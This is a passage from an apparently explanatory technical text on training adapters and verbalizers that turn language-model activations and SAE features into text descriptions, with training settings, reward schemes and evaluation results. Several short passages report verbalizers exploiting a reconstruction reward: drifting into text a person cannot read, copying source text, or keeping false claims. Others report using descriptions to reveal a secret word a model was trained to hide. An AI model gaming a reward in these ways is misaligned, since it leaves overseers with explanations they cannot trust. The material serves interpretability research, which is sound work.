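These hit rates were computed without rescoring, so they can be compared only with each other. The single adapter's one-point lead is statistically significant ($p = 0.0002$) but too small to matter much in practice. The more important result is that the single adapter performed at least as well with 4,097 trained parameters as the alternative did with 131,104.

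The researchers had not expected this, and they offer two explanations. One is that the relation between directions and meanings stays much the same from layer to layer, so an adapter does not need information about which layer a vector came from. The other is that the bias acts as a general soft token that primes the model for the task, rather than correcting for anything specific to a layer.

The two explanations are compatible, and the experiment cannot separate them. The second explains why one bias is enough, but the describing model still has to read directions from different layers through the same map, which requires at least some of the stability described in the first. Scaling all vectors to length one before they enter the adapter probably helps, because it removes the large differences in size between layers. Using several injection scales for each vector probably helps too. The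 single adapter also trained on roughly 32 times as many pairs as each of the others, which alone could explain its small lead.

Sharing works for larger maps as well. For each of four Qwen-2.5 models, Pepper and colleagues trained one full affine map on topic vectors from the whole middle half of the network, for example layers 7 to 20 of a 28-layer model, and it could describe vectors from any of those layers. Other methods do not share in this way. The tuned lens has a separate map for each layer, and so does *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), whose much larger adapters produce several soft tokens per activation. (Among those adapters, which have from about 100 million to just over a billion parameters, a larger size did not steadily lower the loss.)

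### When the describing model is a different one

A scalar affine map can scale and shift a vector but cannot rotate it, so it makes sense only if the vector and the describing model use the same coordinates. If the vector comes from a different model, its dimension may not match the describing model's, and then $\alpha h + b$ is not defined.

A rotation was not enough to line up two models of the same width when Kielian and colleagues replaced token embeddings in Gemma 3 4B with converted embeddings from Qwen3-4B. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Gemma scored 78.7 per cent before the change, 77.5 per cent with an unrestricted linear map, and 53.9 per cent with the best rotation, where guessing gives 50. Both maps produced embeddings of the right average length. The rotated embeddings were also close enough to the originals for a nearest-neighbour search to match almost 98 per cent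 of held-out tokens correctly, so a map can do well on a similarity test and still produce embeddings that are of little use to the receiving model.

Meng and colleagues use a full affine map. They run the same text through a small Gemma 3 model and the 27-billion-parameter one, pair the activations at each token, and fit $Wx + b$ to predict the large model's activation from the small one's. Every token of ordinary text supplies a training pair, so data are far easier to obtain than labelled SAE features.

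Afterwards they apply the map to decoder directions, and the bias drops out. They add a direction $v$ to an existing activation instead of replacing an embedding with it, so what counts is the change that $v$ makes to the output:

$$\bigl(W(h + v) + b\bigr) - (Wh + b) = Wv.$$

The large model had already learned to describe its own directions, so it did not need a bias to produce the right kind of answer.

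### Choosing a map from the data

These results suggest the following procedure.

1. Check whether the vectors come from the describing model or from an unchanged copy of it. If they come from another model, use a full affine map and fit it on paired activations from ordinary text.
2. Otherwise, train a scalar affine map first. It takes little data, and any larger map has to beat it.
3. Run a principal component analysis on the training vectors and count the components that make up 90 per cent of the variance. If there are a few hundred out of several thousand, and the adapter will only have to describe vectors of the same kind, train a full affine map. For topics on Qwen-2.5-7B, this raised recall at 1 from 8.3 per cent with the scalar affine map to 52.6 per cent.
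4. If the vectors fill most of the space, as SAE directions do, avoid the full map. With around 16,000 labelled directions, keep the scalar affine one. With 100,000 or more, try adding a term of rank 16 to 64.
5. If the adapter will have to describe a different kind of vector from those it trained on, prefer the scalar affine map and compare it with the untrained method on the new kind, since on Gemma the untrained method won. Where labels exist for both kinds, training on a mixture is worth a try. The speech experiments point that way, though Pepper's group report no adapter trained on both.
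6. Pool the layers unless a test shows that separate adapters do better.
7. Decide between the remaining candidates by generation, detection or retrieval scores on held-out vectors, whichever is closest to the intended use, and not by validation loss.

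## Choosing the training objective and running the optimisation

Training an adapter means adjusting the numbers in its map to make the known descriptions as probable as possible. This is ordinary supervised learning, except that the trained part is at the model's input and everything after it stays fixed. It takes little compute and works well, but a description's probability is only a proxy for its accuracy. Two newer methods use rewards that don't depend on a description's wording.

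### One training step

For a scalar affine map, Pepper and colleagues use each vector-label pair as follows.

1. Scale the vector to length one, $\hat h = h / \lVert h \rVert_2$.
2. Apply the map to get a soft token, $z = \alpha \hat h + b$.
3. Write out the question, the start of the answer and the known description, and put $z$ in place of the placeholder's embedding.
4. Run the frozen model once over the whole text, and record the probability it gives to each token of the description.
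5. Compute the cross-entropy loss on those tokens.
6. Work backwards through the frozen layers to find how the loss changes with each entry of $z$, and from that how it changes with $\alpha$ and $b$.
7. Move $\alpha$ and $b$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

If the description has tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\bigl(y_t \mid \text{prompt},\, z,\, y_{<t}\bigr).$$

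The loss excludes the question's tokens. When the model predicts $y_t$, it is given the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written something else. One forward pass can therefore score the whole description without generating any text.

Freezing the model leaves its weights alone, but the gradient still has to pass through every layer to reach the input. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$. The gradients for the map are then

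$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = g, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha} = g^\top \hat h,$$

and for a full matrix, $\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial W = g\,\hat h^\top$. For example, take $\hat h = (0.6,\, 0.8)$ and $g = (0.2,\, -0.1)$. The gradient for $\alpha$ is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the update lowers $\alpha$ slightly. It also lowers the first entry of $b$ and raises the second.

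The program averages these gradients over a batch of 256 pairs. Changes to $b$ that would help with only one vector largely cancel out, so the bias ends up holding what the descriptions have in common, such as their length and style.

The prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so Pepper's group add a closing quotation mark and the model's end-of-turn token to every description. This trains the adapter to make the model write one complete phrase and stop. The model is frozen, so the adapter affects its output only through the soft token. Without training, the model tends to keep writing after the first description. For the event-handler feature at scale 1, it defined a small hill, closed the quotation, added a second definition, and then mentioned burial sites.

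### The published settings

The table gives the settings for Llama-3.1-8B and the two that differ for the 70B model.

| Setting | Value | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | AdamW | adapts the step size to each parameter |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | sets the overall size of the steps |
| Warm-up | 10 steps | keeps steps small until AdamW has estimated the gradients' size |
| Schedule | cosine decay | shrinks the steps smoothly so that training settles |
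| Batch size | 256 (128 at 70B) | averages out differences between examples |
| Gradient clipping | 0.5 | limits the effect of one unusual batch |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | pulls the parameters slightly towards zero |
| Initial $\alpha$ | 5 (30 at 70B) | gives the soft token a workable length from the start |
| Passes through the data | 1 to 5 | gives small datasets enough steps |

Pepper and colleagues explain only the number of passes, which depends on dataset size. They made one pass through the topic set, which has roughly 840,000 descriptions, and up to five through smaller sets.

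The learning rate is 200 times the one *SAEExplainer* uses for supervised fine-tuning of a describing model. A small adapter probably needs the higher rate because it is trained for few steps. The Goodfire set for the 8B model has about 41,000 training pairs, or 160 batches per pass. AdamW divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a parameter moves by at most roughly 0.01 per step. Cosine decay halves that on average, so $\alpha$ can move about 0.8 in one pass and 4 in five passes.

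The same arithmetic may explain why the initial value of $\alpha$ matters. The 70B model's Goodfire set provides fewer than 500 batches per pass, so five passes could move $\alpha$ by about 12, which is too little to take it from 5 to 30. Trying several initial values therefore makes sense when adapting these settings to another model, especially with a small dataset.

### Signs of overfitting

A scalar affine adapter hardly overfits, so its training loss is a fair estimate of its loss on new vectors. When a full matrix is trained on SAE directions, the usual sign of overfitting, a gap between training and validation loss, appears late. During the first pass, the program measures the loss on each training example before the adapter has trained on it, so the two losses stay close even if the adapter is already memorising.

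Comparing a large map with a smaller one reveals the problem sooner. On Llama Scope, the full matrix was already performing worse than the scalar affine map with a low-rank term after one pass. A smaller map is therefore worth training alongside any large one, even if only as a reference.

The order of the examples hardly affected how much the full matrix overfitted, but it changed the shape of the loss curves. When Pepper and colleagues reshuffled the data before every pass, the curves had steps between passes, because the adapter saw some examples at the end of one pass and again at the start of the next. With a fixed order, every example returned after the same interval and the curves were smooth. A sudden drop in loss at the start of a pass can therefore come from the shuffling alone.

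### Compute

The compute needed for training depends mainly on the size of the frozen model, because each step runs forwards and backwards through all its layers. The appendix to Pepper's paper gives these training times on A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory. The last column shows GPU-hours, which are the hours multiplied by the number of GPUs.

| Model size | Hours per adapter | GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
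| 7B to 14B | 4 to 6 | 1 | 4 to 6 |
| 32B | 6 to 8 | 2 | 12 to 16 |
| 70B to 72B | 9 to 15 | 3 | 27 to 45 |

According to the paper's main text, training takes about 10 GPU-hours at 70B scale, but the table gives 27 to 45. The figures would agree if the appendix's hours were already summed over the GPUs. That reading also fits better with the appendix's estimate of 50 to 80 GPU-hours for all the training in the paper, since two adapters for the 70B model and one for the 72B model would otherwise take at least 81 by themselves. The paper doesn't make clear which figure is right, so the higher one is safer for planning.

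Evaluation took about 136 GPU-hours, more than training, according to the same appendix. Generation scoring for the 70B model took 59 of those hours because it requires the model to write and then process many new texts.

### Likely wording and right descriptions

Cross-entropy measures how well the adapter predicts what a labeller wrote. Over many examples, an adapter reaches the lowest possible loss by reproducing the labeller's habits exactly, including the mistakes. Training on thousands of pairs averages out random errors but not systematic ones, so if most labels are too broad, the adapter learns to write descriptions that are too broad.

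The loss also counts every token equally, although a few words usually carry the meaning. Suppose a label has eight tokens, six of which are a stock phrase such as "The assistant is providing a list". Raising the probability of those six from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the loss by

$$\tfrac{6}{8}\ln 9 \approx 1.65.$$

In an eight-token description, raising the probability of each of the two informative tokens from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the mean cross-entropy loss by only $\tfrac{2}{8}\ln 10 \approx 0.58$. Most of the drop in an adapter's loss can come from learning the stock phrase that makes up the other six tokens.

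To change the wording of the labels without changing their meaning, Pepper and colleagues converted all the Goodfire labels to capital letters and trained a scalar affine adapter on them. A correct description in lower case would now have a high loss. Yet on 1,000 held-out features, the new adapter had a hit rate of 60.7 per cent, compared with 61.8 per cent for one trained on the ordinary labels, a difference within the margin of error.

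They also report that the injection scale with the lowest loss often differs from the one with the best generation score. Training uses vectors of length one, which corresponds to a scale of 1. In the capital-letters experiment, the hit rate was 28 per cent at a scale of 0.8, 41 per cent at 1.3 and a peak of 43 per cent at 2.1. This is probably because a typical label is the safest prediction when labels are noisy. A fairly weak vector then gives a lower loss because the bias has more influence. A stronger vector gives a more specific description, which is more likely to activate the feature but less likely to match the labeller's words.

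Pepper's group therefore suggest using generation scores as a training signal, an idea they call "RL from internal rewards". They did not try it.

### Rewarding descriptions that activate the feature

*SAEExplainer* implements something close to this idea, but it trains the describing model with LoRA (small trained additions to the model's weights) instead of training a map at the input. For layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers used preference optimisation, which needs pairs of descriptions with one marked as better.

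1. Fine-tune the describing model on Neuronpedia labels for 20,000 features, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
2. Take 10,000 other features and have the model write six different descriptions of each.
3. Have a language model write four texts from each description, and run the model under study on them. The description's score is the feature's highest activation on any of the four.
4. Drop features for which no description reaches a minimum activation, or for which the best and worst scores differ by less than 10 per cent of the best.
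5. Mark the highest-scoring description as the winner. As the loser, take the best of those that score at least 15 per cent lower. If there are none, take the worst.
6. Train the model to prefer the winners, then repeat the procedure with the improved model.

If the six descriptions score 8, 7.5, 6, 3, 0 and 0, the winner is the one with 8. The one with 7.5 is too close to count as worse, so the loser is the one with 6. Choosing a high-scoring loser makes the model learn from small differences, such as "ships" versus "ships of the Royal Navy", instead of from obvious failures.

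The loss for a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability under a copy from the start of the round, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and falls as the winner gains probability relative to the loser. The constant $\beta$ (0.1 in the first round and 0.15 in the second) controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The activations only determine which description wins, so no gradient has to pass through the text-generation step.

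The table shows the results for 300 unseen features per layer. The score is the percentage of new sentences on which the feature reaches at least half its recorded maximum, which is a stricter test than Pepper's hit rate.

| Model and layer | Default Neuronpedia labels | Labels by GPT-5 | Labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | *SAEExplainer* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
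| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

The describing model was trained on the default labels, so it clearly did better than the labels it learned from. Of the three stages, fine-tuning without preference training had the lowest scores, which suggests that the activation reward caused the improvement. For one Gemma feature, the description after fine-tuning was "HTML tags and their attributes", which never activated the feature. After the first round of preference training, the description named the opening tag for a table footnote, which also failed to activate it. After the second round, it named the superscript tag and scored 100 per cent.

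A gain on this score is not surprising, because the reward measures nearly the same thing, even though the researchers used different prompts for training and testing. In a more independent test, a judge sees three sets of texts and uses only the description to pick out the set written while the researchers amplified the feature. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, *SAEExplainer* scored 76 per cent, against 69 for the default labels and 70 for GPT-5's. Its lead over GPT-5's labels falls just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.058$).

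Optimising for activation also makes descriptions narrower, a known bias of generation scoring. When the researchers increased the number of candidates per feature from two to six to ten, the generation score kept rising while the score on the amplification test kept falling. They interpreted this as a trade-off between activating the feature strongly and capturing its broader meaning, and settled on six. Because of step 4, a feature also drops out if none of its six descriptions activates it, so the model gets no further training on the features it describes worst.

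For the 8B model, fine-tuning and each round of preference training take about an hour each on one A100, and building the pairs takes three to four hours per round. The total is a moderate 9 to 11 GPU-hours, about twice as many as Pepper's adapter takes for a model of that size.

### Rewarding text that can rebuild the activation

Generation scores require an SAE feature to activate, but an ordinary activation from the middle of a text has no such feature and no label. Nobody can check directly whether a description of that activation is right, so in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic trains a second model to rebuild the activation from the description. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

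Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method in full. Both parts begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation as a soft token and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned affine map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate $R(z)$ of the original. All activations have length one, and the loss is the average squared error,

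$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\bigl[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2\bigr],$$

where $V$ is the verbalizer. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar h \rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the loss is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Always predicting the mean would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1.

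Training the reconstructor is simple, since it is a regression from text to vector. Training the verbalizer is harder because sampled text separates it from the error, and gradients cannot pass through the sampling. It therefore learns by reinforcement learning. For each activation, it writes a group of descriptions, and the reward for each is minus the reconstruction error. An algorithm called GRPO compares each reward with the group's average:

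$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

If four descriptions have errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, their $A_i$ values are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the first description more likely and the last less likely. Both models update on every batch, so the reconstructor keeps adapting to the verbalizer's descriptions.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. Without preparation, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never been trained on mid-layer activations in place of embeddings, and some early runs ended in garbled text even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente's group therefore give both models a supervised warm start. They cut off passages at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation at the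 last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

After the warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. It rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the total number of steps by the same factor. The model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, by kitft, reports an FVE of 0.752 on the training data for a released version that reads layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B.

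During reinforcement learning, a Kullback–Leibler penalty grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, this keeps the verbalizer from drifting into text that the reconstructor can exploit but a person cannot understand. The verbalizer could also exploit the objective by copying the source text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some verbatim quotation, but many of the source texts are too long to fit in a description.

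This method takes far more compute than training a small adapter. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. A small adapter may still be useful within the method. The verbalizer normally receives the activation multiplied by a fixed constant, and replacing that constant with a learned affine map helped slightly in informal experiments.

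Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. It uses the same round trip from activation to text and back, with reinforcement learning and a penalty on drift. The warm start is different, according to *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026). Chalnev's verbalizer first learns to answer questions about activations and to predict the surrounding tokens, so it doesn't need summaries from another model.

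### What the reconstruction reward misses

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much the warm start determines the final descriptions. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbalizer reliably repeated it after supervised training, because that objective rewards likely wording. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the sentence had disappeared. It was the same for every activation, so it gave the reconstructor no information, and it used up part of the 150-token limit.

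The reconstruction reward removes empty phrases that cross-entropy would preserve, but it doesn't require the remaining text to be true. In one experiment, Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for the warm start. After reinforcement learning, the FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 with normal summaries, even though nearly all the verbalizer's claims were still false. The false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly, which may be enough for a fairly good reconstruction. A version trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached 0.67.

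Lek and colleagues identify a different gap. Some true information earns no reward at all, even from a perfect reconstructor. Suppose that a description leaves several activations possible, with mean $\mu$. If the activations and the prediction all have length one, the lowest achievable error is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert_2.$$

A description reduces the error only if it changes the mean of the activations that fit it. For example, if four equally likely activations point right, left, up and down, their mean is zero and the error is 2. The correct description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the mean of right and left is also zero, so the error is still 2.

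An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and rewards the verbalizer for helping to remove the noise. If the true activation points right and the noisy copy points halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" is enough to identify the true direction, so the verbalizer earns a reward. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept substantial gains in useful information while limiting the growth of unsupported claims and badly written text. It still rewards prediction of the activation, so it can reward false wording that improves the prediction.

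Training for longer does not close these gaps. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained verbalizers for Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, with 256 activations per batch, eight descriptions per activation and a learning rate of 0.000005. Results on all their tests improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions kept getting better at revealing a secret word that the model had learned to hide. But they got worse at indicating when a book was written or which technique the model had used on a maths problem, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. The researchers suggest that details more useful for reconstruction replaced less useful ones.

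Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded accuracy directly, using a judge model that compared the descriptions with the source text, rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which made them hard to prove false. Adding it only for a final 50 steps made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that the verbalizer became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations.

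## Setting the injection scale and comparing the output with the training labels

Training sets the adapter's parameters but not the injection scale. The adapter trains only on vectors of length one, but longer inputs often give better descriptions, and the best length differs from vector to vector. Pepper and colleagues therefore run each vector at several scales and choose among the resulting descriptions. Much of an adapter's advantage over its training labels depends on that choice.

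### From one vector to six candidates

At inference, each vector goes through the following steps.

1. Divide the vector by its length, $\hat h = h / \lVert h \rVert_2$.
2. Multiply it by a scale $s$ from a fixed grid of twelve values between 0.1 and 23.3, each roughly 1.6 times the one before.
3. Apply the map to get the soft token, and put it at the placeholder in the usual question.
4. Let the frozen model write until it closes the quotation mark.
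5. Do this at six neighbouring scales, which gives six candidate descriptions.
6. Score the candidates, keep the best one and rescore it on fresh texts.

A trial run on a small subset determines which six scales to use for each combination of method and dataset. For the 70B model, the scales range from 0.5 to 5.5 for the scalar affine adapter and from 0.8 to 8.9 for the one with a low-rank term.

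With a scalar affine adapter, the soft token is

$$z = \alpha s \hat h + b.$$

The scale multiplies the input but not the bias, so it sets their relative size. If $\alpha$ is 5, its starting value for the 8B model, the input's contribution has a length of 0.5 at the smallest scale in the grid and 116.5 at the largest, while the bias $b$ stays the same. These scales do not carry over to other set-ups. Kharlapenko and colleagues, who used no adapter and inserted the vectors at layer 2 of Gemma 2B, often got their best explanations at scales between 30 and 50.

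An adapter widens the range of injection scales that work. A web summary by Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) gives approximate counts for 3,243 Llama Scope features. A scale works for a feature if at least one of ten texts written from the description activates that feature.

| Method | No scale works | One to five work | All six work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,661 | 1,292 | 290 |
| Trained adapter | 1,018 | 1,321 | 904 |

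Based on the full counts, a scale picked at random from the six works about a quarter of the time without the adapter and about half the time with it, so trying only one scale is still quite risky even with the adapter.

Meng and colleagues, who fine-tune the describing model, report much less sensitivity to the strength of the injected vector, which they express as a fraction of the typical length of the activations it is added to. Agreement with the reference labels on their main test set stayed between 50.6 and 53.6 per cent for strengths from 0.1 to 1, and dropped to 18.9 per cent only at 0.01. However, they trained a new model for each strength, so their result shows that a model can learn to read vectors at almost any reasonable strength, but not that it can read them at a strength it did not train on.

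The sixth step is harder outside an experiment, because an ordinary activation has no SAE feature to score the six descriptions against. The user can't rank them directly, but the similarity between the injected vector and the model's internal state is an indirect signal. In tests by Kharlapenko's group, a peak similarity above roughly 0.01 usually meant that some scale gave a good explanation. But one feature with a high peak got only wrong explanations, another with a low peak got partly correct ones, and the right threshold varied by layer. Those tests used the untrained method, so the threshold may differ with an adapter.

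### What the bias and the input contribute

The experiment with labels in capital letters shows the effect of the bias. Every label in that training set was in capitals, and only the bias in a scalar affine adapter can store something common to all vectors. Pepper's group then counted how many descriptions of 1,000 held-out features were in capitals at each of six scales. The last column shows the adapter's output for one of those features, the event-handler feature.

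| Scale | In capitals | Hit rate | Description of the event-handler feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 12.6% | THE ASSISTANT IS EXPLAINING HOW TO USE A NEW CONCEPT OR FEATURE |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% | THE ASSISTANT IS EXPLAINING HOW TO HANDLE OR PROCESS INPUT |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% | EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% | EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING |
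| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% | A FUNCTION THAT WILL BE CALLED WHEN SOMETHING HAPPENS |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% | the English preposition "on" or "at" |

At the lowest scale, the descriptions match the trained style perfectly, but their content is mostly generic. As the scale rises, the input influences the output more and the descriptions become more specific, until the model stops using the trained format and the descriptions lose much of their accuracy. The style changes abruptly: for 63 per cent of the features, the descriptions were in capitals up to a scale of 2.1 and in ordinary type above it. Nearly all the others switched one step earlier or later.

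No single scale suits every feature. When the researchers picked the best of the six candidate descriptions for each feature, 58 per cent of those picked were in capitals. The rest came from scales at which the bias no longer controlled the style. Counting only descriptions in capitals lowered the overall hit rate from 60.7 to 51.1 per cent.

When an adapter's input is a vector of zeros, its output is just its bias. Pepper and colleagues collected the most likely description and some random samples for each of five adapters.

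| Model and training data | Likeliest description | Subjects of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Goodfire | the assistant is providing a list of options | the assistant explaining or proposing something |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | references to specific locations | measurements, software development, databases |
| Llama-3.1-8B, topics | the composer of Eugene Onegin | Turgenev, Soviet filmmakers, Russian émigré authors |
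| Qwen-2.5-7B, topics | a psychedelic rock band of the 1960s | the Beatles, Elton John, synthesizers |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, topics | the 1976 Ebola outbreak in Zaire | Darwin, dinosaur extinction, particle accelerators |

When given the zero vector, the SAE-trained adapters describe broad categories and the topic-trained ones describe particular subjects. The choice of subject looks like an accident of training, because it differs between models trained on the same list of encyclopedia topics. One model's adapter describes something Russian, for example, and another's describes rock music. This makes the zero vector a useful first check on any new adapter. If the Llama adapter describes an unknown activation as a Russian novelist, that description may come from the adapter's bias rather than the activation.

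These experiments also show that much of the bias's 85 per cent share of the fall in loss comes from learning style, so that share does not measure accuracy. At a scale of 0.5, the adapter trained on capitals always reproduces the style, but only one text in eight activates the right feature.

The bias still affects accuracy, but indirectly. The untrained method already tries six scales, so a scalar affine adapter mainly adds $b$. On the Goodfire features of the 8B model, that addition raises the hit rate from 36.4 to 59.2 per cent, even though $b$ holds no information about any particular feature. It probably does this by changing the kind of answer the model gives. Without training, the model treats the vector as a word and writes a dictionary entry. For a feature that responds to words beginning with "Char", one of the explanations Kharlapenko's group got was about giving and gifts, apparently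 because of the word "charity". Meng's group, whose model had trained on feature labels, got "gu- prefix" for a comparable feature that responds to words such as "guarana" and "gucci".

### The event-handler feature in detail

The event-handler feature is number 41101 in Goodfire's SAE for the 8B model. Its training label, about completing a code snippet, has a hit rate of 2 per cent. The untrained descriptions have hit rates of 0 to 17 per cent, and those from a trained adapter have hit rates of 98 to 100 per cent.

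The feature was not in the training set, so the adapter could not have memorised a description for it. Fifty other features share its vague label, and an adapter that had learned to connect code with that label would have repeated it here. This adapter named event listeners and callback functions instead, so it must have learned to describe directions of this kind better from other training examples.

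A description that scores 100 per cent might fit other features in the same SAE equally well, since they may also respond to event-handling code. McCann proposes a score for how well a description distinguishes a feature from similar ones, but nobody has yet applied it to adapters. For a feature $f$ and a similar feature $g$, the test uses one text that activates only $f$ and one that activates only $g$. A judge model reads the description of $f$ and estimates how likely each text is to activate $f$. The score is the share of such pairs in which the text that activates $f$ gets the higher estimate, averaged over several similar features. A description that fits $f$ and $g$ equally well scores about 0.5, however accurate it is.

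Pepper and colleagues chose this feature as a striking example. To show that it isn't unique, they counted the features for which the original label and its five paraphrases never produced an activation, while at least one of the adapter's descriptions did so in all ten attempts. They found 30 among 4,541 held-out Goodfire features (0.7 per cent) and 87 among 3,243 from Llama Scope (2.7 per cent), so such a complete reversal is rare. They do not report how many features show the opposite, where the label always works and the adapter never does.

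### Where adapters beat their training labels

The average over all held-out features is the more useful comparison. Each row below shows the best adapter trained on the same family of SAEs, with six candidates for every method.

| Features and model | Measure | Adapter | Original label | Label and five paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, Llama 70B | hit rate | 69.7% | 50.0% | 60.4% |
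| Goodfire, Llama 70B | detection F1 | 0.760 | 0.673 | 0.701 |
| Goodfire, Llama 8B | hit rate | 59.2% | 50.8% | 56.1% |
| Llama Scope, Llama 8B | hit rate | 46.1% | 36.6% | 41.1% |
| Llama Scope, Llama 8B | detection F1 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.712 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 9B | hit rate | 38.9% | 32.6% | 39.1% |

At 70B, the adapter is ahead on both measures, and its lead over the paraphrases is several times the sampling error. It produces a description that works at least once for 83.2 per cent of features, compared with 79.8 per cent for the paraphrases.

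On Llama Scope, the adapters beat the training labels on generation but not on detection. The adapter with a low-rank term ties with the labels on detection, while the scalar affine adapter, which has the higher hit rate, scores slightly below them at 0.706. An adapter trained on Goodfire's labels does even better on generation, at 47.6 per cent, but worse on detection, at 0.677. Detection somewhat favours the original labels, so a tie is a respectable result, but it does not support a general claim that the adapter's descriptions are better.

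On Gemma, adding five rewordings to the original label works as well as training an adapter on labels for 131,000 features, at least when a test is available to pick the best label.

That condition applies to the other rows too. The adapter trained on capitals, which does about as well as the ordinary one after selection, had a hit rate of at most 43 per cent at any single scale. Goodfire's own labels average 51 per cent on features from the same SAE. The two figures come from different samples, but the smaller sample was probably not a hard one, since the ordinary adapter scored slightly higher on it than on the full set. An 8B adapter limited to one scale would probably do worse than the labels it learned from, and its lead seems to come from choosing among six scales. Pepper's group report no hit rates by scale for the 70B model, so it is unclear whether its larger lead would remain without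 selection.

The paraphrases are meant to correct for selection but do so only in part. All six versions of a label mean the same thing, while an adapter's candidates range from broad to narrow, so selecting the best one can raise the adapter's score more. Pepper and colleagues regard this range as a strength because different uses need different labels. For the 20 features on which the two scores disagreed most, the scalar affine adapter's best descriptions came from a median scale of 0.8 for detection and 2.1 for generation. Users can start at the low end of the grid to find a broad category, or at the high end to find the most typical trigger.

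### How a fitted map can improve on its data

An adapter can do better than the labels it is trained on. Pepper's group compare this to regression, in which a fitted line can be closer to the truth than the measurements are. The table shows the least-squares line for two sets of wrong measurements when the true relation is $y = 2x$.

| $x$ | True value | Random errors | Fitted line | All 1 too high | Fitted line |
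|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 5.8 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 7.4 | 9 | 9 |

In the first set, every measurement is too high or too low by 1, and the line is never off by more than 0.6. In the second, the errors are all in the same direction. The line fits the measurements perfectly and reproduces the error at every point, because its intercept includes that error. The bias $b$ has the same role in an adapter.

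Cross-entropy training has an effect comparable to averaging, although descriptions themselves can't be averaged. For example, 100 features might have similar directions, with 40 labels that mention event handlers and 60 wrong labels that all differ. The adapter that minimises the loss makes the model give "event handlers" a probability of about 0.4 and each wrong label about 0.01, so the most likely description is correct. If the 60 wrong labels were identical, the most likely description would be wrong. The event-handler feature probably benefited from wrong labels that differed, since only 51 of about 45,000 features have its vague label.

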